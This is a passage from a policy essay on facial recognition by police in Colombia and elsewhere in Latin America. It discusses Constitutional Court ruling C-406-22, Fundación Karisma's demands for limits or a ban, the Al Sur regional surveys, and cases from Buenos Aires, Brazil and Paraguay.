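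The Court went further than Karisma had asked. It removed the word "prevention" altogether, according to the official summary, the Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia C-406-22* (2022). For identification and prosecution, it limited access to the judicial police, the officers who investigate crimes under the direction of prosecutors. They may use private cameras only within a criminal investigation and with a judge's prior authorisation, although the judge can review the use afterwards when someone is caught in the act. The Corte Constitucional (2023) stood by this decision when article 48 was challenged again.

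The Court objected that the legislature had not defined prevention and that no reliable evidence showed that giving the police access to private cameras would reduce crime. The Medellín study supports this doubt, because the cameras there appear to have worked without closer monitoring. The Court was also concerned about what happens to footage after it is recorded. It noted that until recently a person had to watch a video to interpret it, but artificial intelligence and large-scale data analysis are now used as well.

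One judge, Antonio José Lizarazo Ocampo, dissented in part and made the best case for the police. He argued that preventing crime is a central police duty under the constitution and that requiring a judge's permission for preventive work would severely restrict it. He thought the safeguards the Court attached to article 237 in 2020 were enough. His objection is serious, because an officer trying to stop a robbery can't wait for a hearing. It is less persuasive as a defence of permanent monitoring, which the police plan well in advance.

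The ruling covers private security cameras, so it does not decide whether the police may run face matching on TransMilenio's cameras. Its reasoning still matters for ABIS, because it would be odd if officers needed a judge's authorisation to identify a suspect from a shop's recording but not to search the faces of most of the adult population. The Universidad Externado, which also took part in the case, compared access to private cameras with a selective search of a database. It cited a 2007 judgment that generally requires a judge's prior approval for investigative measures that affect fundamental rights. An ABIS search is even closer to a selective database search. The Registraduría's records are sensitive whoever keeps them, even if the police could argue that they already belong to the state.

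Karisma asserts in its inventory that facial recognition serves no preventive purpose, because the police can only use it after an offence to identify those responsible. That is largely true of retrospective searches with ABIS, but live systems can keep a banned fan out of a stadium or lead officers to a wanted man before he offends again. The 2023 trial provides no evidence on whether live systems prevent much crime, so Karisma would do better to say that the benefit is unproven. The claim does not help its legal case either, because after the 2022 judgment, identifying a suspect in a criminal investigation is easier to defend than open-ended prevention.

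### What Karisma demands

Karisma's first choice is that the Registraduría's database should contain no facial biometric records, because their mere existence makes abuse easier. If the records stay, the inventory asks for the following:

- clear limits on what the police may use them for and which units have access, excluding mass surveillance and profiling
- clear standards for when a face search is valid as a way to identify someone, always with judicial authorisation
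- openness about what the system can do, and audits of how reliable it is
- digital security for the stored records, to prevent leaks and illegitimate use
- a legal duty on the police to tell people when they have identified them by face or fingerprint

Removing the face records would be the most effective protection because there would be no database to misuse or leak. It would also have the greatest drawbacks, because the police would lose a way to identify suspects and unknown victims, and the Registraduría would lose the face check that helps expose people who carry someone else's identity card. The fallback demands would keep most of these benefits. They would probably also rule out live scanning of every passenger, but that depends on what counts as mass surveillance, which a statute would have to define.

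The duty to notify is unusually detailed. The police would have to give the place, date, time and reason for the identification, the image used and its source, and a reliability rate for the result. These details would let a wrongly identified person challenge the match, and more effectively if the notice also included the software version, the threshold and the measured error rates. A law would also need to allow some delay so that the police don't alert suspects during an investigation.

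Enforcement is the weak point. Valdés and de Brigard report that in 2014 the SIC sanctioned a company that had obtained data revealing a woman's pregnancy, without her informed consent, to offer her stem cell preservation. But under article 23 of Law 1581, the SIC can fine only private parties. If it suspects a public authority of a violation, it has to refer the case to the Procuraduría, which disciplines public officials. The Corte Constitucional observed in 2022 that Colombia has no independent authority to ensure that video surveillance is used only for its stated purposes.

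Karisma wants the Procuraduría to oversee the servers that store body camera recordings, but it does not name an auditor for face searches. Requiring judicial authorisation would only partly address this, because a judge sees only the searches that the police bring to court. To find the others, an auditor would need a complete log of ABIS queries that records the officer, the case number and the source of the image for each one.

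## Limits or a ban: Karisma in the regional campaigns

Like several other Latin American countries, Colombia adopted facial recognition without first passing a law about it. Much of the evidence for this comes from Al Sur, a consortium of digital rights organisations to which Karisma belongs. In April and May 2021, Al Sur's members surveyed government facial recognition projects in nine countries. Karisma and six other organisations designed the method. Three Karisma researchers collected the Colombian data, and one of them, Juan Diego Castañeda, also reviewed the text.

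*Reconocimiento facial en América Latina*, by Venturini and Garay, counted 38 initiatives: 22 were active, eight were in preparation, three were pilots and five had ended. The researchers filled in the same form for every project, recording the supplier, the contract, the legal basis and any consultation, impact study or audit. They sent information requests, interviewed officials and companies, searched the press and government websites, and consulted journalists and activists in each country.

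There was a legal basis to cite for only 14 of the 38 systems, and most of those rules dealt with something else, such as ordinary cameras or fare evasion. Almost no authority had consulted the public. The exception was in Chile, where elected regional councillors had discussed a surveillance system. In Buenos Aires, organisations could send letters about the city's bill, but a planned discussion in the legislature's human rights committee never took place.

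The 38 initiatives include identity checks on Brazilian pensioners as well as street cameras, so the total is a poor guide to how common live facial recognition was. Five had been stopped or abandoned by 2021. Judges stopped two, both on São Paulo's metro, and the other three failed for practical reasons. TransMilenio's 2015 system and a Chilean scheme against fare evasion never started, and Chile withdrew an identity app because of faults and weak security.

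### What the surveys found in Colombia

The 2021 survey covered five Colombian initiatives, including both ABIS and TransMilenio's first system, as well as camera tests for Ágata, Bogotá's data analytics agency. ABIS has been running since 2017, and its contract was worth about 11,300 million pesos (US$2.9 million), nearly as much as TransMilenio's. Herta Security, a Spanish subcontractor, moved photographs into the new database and installed its own applications.

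Herta also supplied software for a live project that is not among the five. Biometric Update's *Governments, vendors less skittish about promoting facial recognition sales* describes a plan to compare images from 80 cameras in Medellín with 19,000 faces, almost four times as many as in the 2023 TransMilenio trial. The list includes people with outstanding warrants and people who might help the police with a search, so the police could not say that a judge had already ordered the arrest of everyone on it, as they could of the TransMilenio list.

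Two of the three audits that Venturini and Garay found in the whole region were Colombian, but one was only an announcement by Bogotá's mayor that outsiders might audit Ágata, and the other was a university's supervision of the installation and operation of TransMilenio's equipment. In a disciplinary case that closed in 2021, investigators also charged two former deputy managers of Bogotá's security fund with negligence for ignoring warnings about the TransMilenio system's missing database.

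Al Sur repeated the survey in late 2024 and early 2025. *Reconocimiento facial* (Brodersen, 2025), an article in the Argentine newspaper Clarín based on interviews with the survey's researchers, gives the new total as 83 initiatives in 15 countries. That total includes the original 38, even those that had already ended, and 45 that the first survey did not list. The new survey also covers more countries, so the totals do not show that facial recognition more than doubled in four years. Argentina's rise from four active systems to six is a fairer measure of growth. Chile has the most active systems, followed by Brazil. In Colombia, the fieldwork predates the cameras that Bucaramanga and Cartagena installed in 2026.

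### What the global call would prohibit

Access Now, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and three other organisations drafted the *Open letter calling for a global ban on biometric recognition technologies* (2021). In *Biometric tech in public spaces enable discriminatory surveillance*, Fundación Karisma announced that it was joining them, along with more than 170 other human rights advocates. The list of signatories on Access Now's *Ban Biometric Surveillance*, last updated in December 2021, omits Karisma but includes Derechos Digitales and several other organisations that worked on the Al Sur survey. The omission may be clerical, and Karisma's own notice makes its support clear.

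The call is mainly about identification. It would not stop people from unlocking a phone with their face, though its drafters worry about verification systems that build large central databases. They want governments to prohibit:

- surveillance with these technologies in public places, including public transport, by any public body
- private use in places such as stadiums, schools, workplaces and parks, where it could enable mass or discriminatory surveillance
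- police access to information that companies obtain in this way, except for audits
- the use of the results as evidence to prosecute or detain anyone
- public purchases of the technology for these purposes

They also want the authorities to tell people who were scanned without knowing it, and to compensate those who suffered harm.

The drafters' case does not depend on error rates. They accept that better training data could make facial recognition more accurate, but argue that this would make it a better tool for surveillance. They also argue that people may stay away from a protest merely because cameras might identify them, that governments will find new uses for a system once they have it, and that no oversight could rule out abuse.

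The argument about protest is persuasive because marchers can't see the safeguards on a police server. A ban is also easier to enforce than limits. An inspector who finds face-matching software connected to a street camera knows at once that someone has broken the ban, but has to go through an authority's logs to check that it respects a limit.

The drafters are less convincing when they write that any security benefits will "always be vastly outweighed" by violations of rights. That depends partly on how large the benefits are, which they do not estimate. They also reject a moratorium because they believe further study would only confirm their view, but they cannot know that in advance.

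### Whether Karisma can want both limits and a ban

In 2018 Karisma said that cameras need not disappear, and asked for a separate public assessment before anyone added face matching. Karisma's *Cámaras InDiscretas* (2020) still complained that policymakers were ignoring the effects of such systems on human rights. A government could meet that complaint by carrying out a proper assessment, an option the global call rules out. In 2023 Karisma set out detailed limits on police face searches, including a requirement for a judge's authorisation.

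The call for a ban does not cover ordinary cameras, so it does not contradict Karisma's position on them. Karisma's position on live facial recognition hardened between 2018 and 2021, unless it had always expected such systems to fail the assessment. Its 2023 demands rule out mass surveillance, so they are compatible with a ban on live use.

Karisma's 2023 demands and the open letter are harder to reconcile on retrospective searches. If a detective took a still from a TransMilenio camera and searched for the face in ABIS, Karisma's demands could allow this as a way to identify a suspect, provided a judge approved it. The open letter does not distinguish between live and later identification. If a search for a single suspect counts as the kind of surveillance the letter condemns, the result would be inadmissible in court. If only mass or discriminatory use counts, the search could go ahead.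 Karisma's demands fit only the narrower reading, but at least one of the letter's drafters, Amnesty International, now goes further. Its *Sensing the Surveillance State* (2026) calls for laws against facial recognition used for mass surveillance or "used for identification purposes".

Karisma's position, taken across its documents, is roughly to ban live identification and strictly limit retrospective searches. That policy would be coherent, but the time between filming and searching is a poor basis for deciding what to ban, because police could record a station all day and identify everyone in the footage overnight. It would be better to allow a search for one person's face in connection with a specific offence, and to forbid turning the faces of a whole crowd into templates, whether live or later.

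Even narrow searches can threaten protest. *Uso de sistemas de reconocimiento facial y ciberpatrullaje en contextos de protesta* (Camacho Gutiérrez, 2025) describes how the Argentine authorities reportedly used LUNA, a Russian program, after a 2022 demonstration at which some people threw stones at Congress. They compared security footage and press pictures with the national civil registry. The case file gave a "99.19%" probability that two images showed the same person, although similarity scores are not probabilities. In March 2025 the security ministry reportedly ordered the arrest of at least 29 people it had identified with LUNA at a pensioners' march.

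A ban covering only live systems would probably have affected neither case. Police can legitimately use a face search to look for someone who broke a window, but not for everyone who attended a march. A judge can tell these uses apart only if the police must name the offence and show what the person in the picture was doing.

### Buenos Aires had rules

The case for regulation begins with the fact that police forces already have the technology. *Regulating facial recognition in Latin America* (Caeiro, 2022), a study for the British think tank Chatham House, lists eight countries with past or current deployments, including Colombia, and draws policy lessons from Buenos Aires and São Paulo. A legislature that won't take facial recognition away from the police might still agree to restrict watchlists, require audits and give people a way to challenge a match. Campaigners who accept only a ban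 may end up with no limits at all. Regulation would also preserve any benefits the technology has.

Buenos Aires had rules for its live system, which from 2019 compared faces on the city's cameras with those of people on a national wanted list. Carolina Martínez Elebi, who co-wrote the newer Al Sur report, told Brodersen that facial recognition is not such an efficient tool because it produces systematic errors. The errors are real, but a system that makes them can still find many wanted people. Her better argument is that focused police work and ordinary cameras are less intrusive ways to look for fugitives.

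A ministerial resolution set strict limits on the system and required the authorities to destroy data once a court order expired. A city law provided for a special committee of legislators to monitor video surveillance.

The rules did not protect Guillermo Ibarrola, whom police detained in 2019 after confusing him with a fugitive of the same name. He tried to explain the mistake, but according to Derechos Digitales the authorities corrected it only after six days, while moving him to a provincial prison. The shared name suggests that the wanted list contained the wrong man's details, in which case the software may have recognised his face correctly. Amnesty International blames poor data in the wanted list for several wrongful detentions. A more accurate algorithm would not have helped Ibarrola, but checking the warrant carefully on the first day might have.

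In 2020 two Argentine organisations, the digital rights group ODIA and the human rights group CELS, sued the city. The case revealed that the city had retrieved biometric data from the national registry about ten million times, although the wanted list held no more than 40,000 people. A technical analysis also found that the search system included 15,459 people whom the city had added even though they were not on the wanted list. A court suspended the system in 2022, and it was still suspended in August 2026.

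Supporters of a ban can point out that the city broke its own limits on a huge scale and that it took a lawsuit to show how far. The court suspended the system because the city had exceeded those limits, so supporters of regulation can answer that the rules eventually worked. The argument for a ban is stronger for Colombia, which has no independent authority to check that video surveillance keeps to its stated purpose. Without one, a Colombian city could break similar rules for years without anyone outside noticing.

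The Argentine victory was also local. Brodersen reports that systems remain active in Tigre and Salta and that new projects are advancing in Santa Fe, Mendoza and Quilmes. Buenos Aires has expanded its camera network and refuses to say where the cameras are.

### Brazil and Paraguay

Brazil has no specific law on facial recognition, according to researchers cited in O Jacaré's *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025). One of the research groups, CESeC, documented 24 failures between 2019 and April 2025. The true number is probably higher, because many people the police stop and release never tell a researcher or a journalist. An error rate also can't be calculated from the 24 cases without the number of scans.

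Public warnings have not stopped the police in Brazil. Balla (2026) recounts in *When surveillance becomes part of the landscape* that Derechos Digitales published an alert the day before Lady Gaga's free concert in Rio de Janeiro in 2025. The authorities still set up 18 checkpoints with facial recognition, and they used it again for Shakira's in 2026. The courts and the data protection authority have had more effect. The courts stopped the two São Paulo metro projects, and the authority began investigating 23 football clubs after finding irregularities. Facial recognition is still compulsory at the entrances of stadiums with 20,000 or more seats.

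In Paraguay, the digital rights organisation TEDIC has been requesting official information about facial recognition since 2018. TEDIC (2025) criticised the replies as opaque and concluded that the state had bought and used the cameras without an adequate legal framework. The requests have uncovered some contracts but have not led to a suspension like the one in Buenos Aires.

Paraguay's experience also shows a risk in Karisma's demand for a statute. A 2024 law on violence in sport allows facial recognition cameras at stadium entrances. TEDIC's *Con mi Cara No* reports that two journalists discovered, through information requests, that the national sports secretariat had signed a US$1.73 million agreement for the equipment in October 2023. The law therefore authorised a purchase that officials had already made. Venturini and Garay had warned in 2021 that most attempts at regulation seemed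 more concerned with validating the technology than with balancing it against rights. A Colombian statute would satisfy the demand for a legal basis even if it let the police search any face, so Karisma needs to insist on limits to the technology's use as much as on a statute.

### Which tactics Karisma uses

Like TEDIC, Karisma relies on information requests and public contracts for evidence, and it has argued before the Constitutional Court in a case that someone else brought. It does not appear to have sued over a facial recognition system in use, an approach that worked in Buenos Aires. TransMilenio's systems were poor targets for a lawsuit because the first never ran and the second lasted 30 days. ABIS and Bucaramanga's new cameras are better targets.

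A lawsuit could produce evidence that Karisma's usual methods can't. The ten million retrievals and the 15,459 unauthorised entries came out in court proceedings, and an order to disclose ABIS query logs could show whether Colombian police search for people without a proper reason. But litigation is slow, and Karisma might lose. A ruling that the current law is sufficient would strengthen the police's position.

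Karisma has also raised its concerns with the UN Human Rights Committee, in a joint submission with Privacy International. Other members of Al Sur also appeal to the UN. In November 2025, Camacho Gutiérrez wrote to the UN rapporteur on freedom of assembly on behalf of Derechos Digitales. She cited both Al Sur surveys, so her evidence included Karisma's Colombian data. She also raised the police's 2019 announcement of a helicopter with facial recognition, calling the use of the technology "supposed" and its deterrent effect on protest "potential". A UN recommendation could help Karisma persuade a Colombian judge that face matching needs stricter rules than ordinary video, though it would not oblige Bucaramanga to switch off its cameras.
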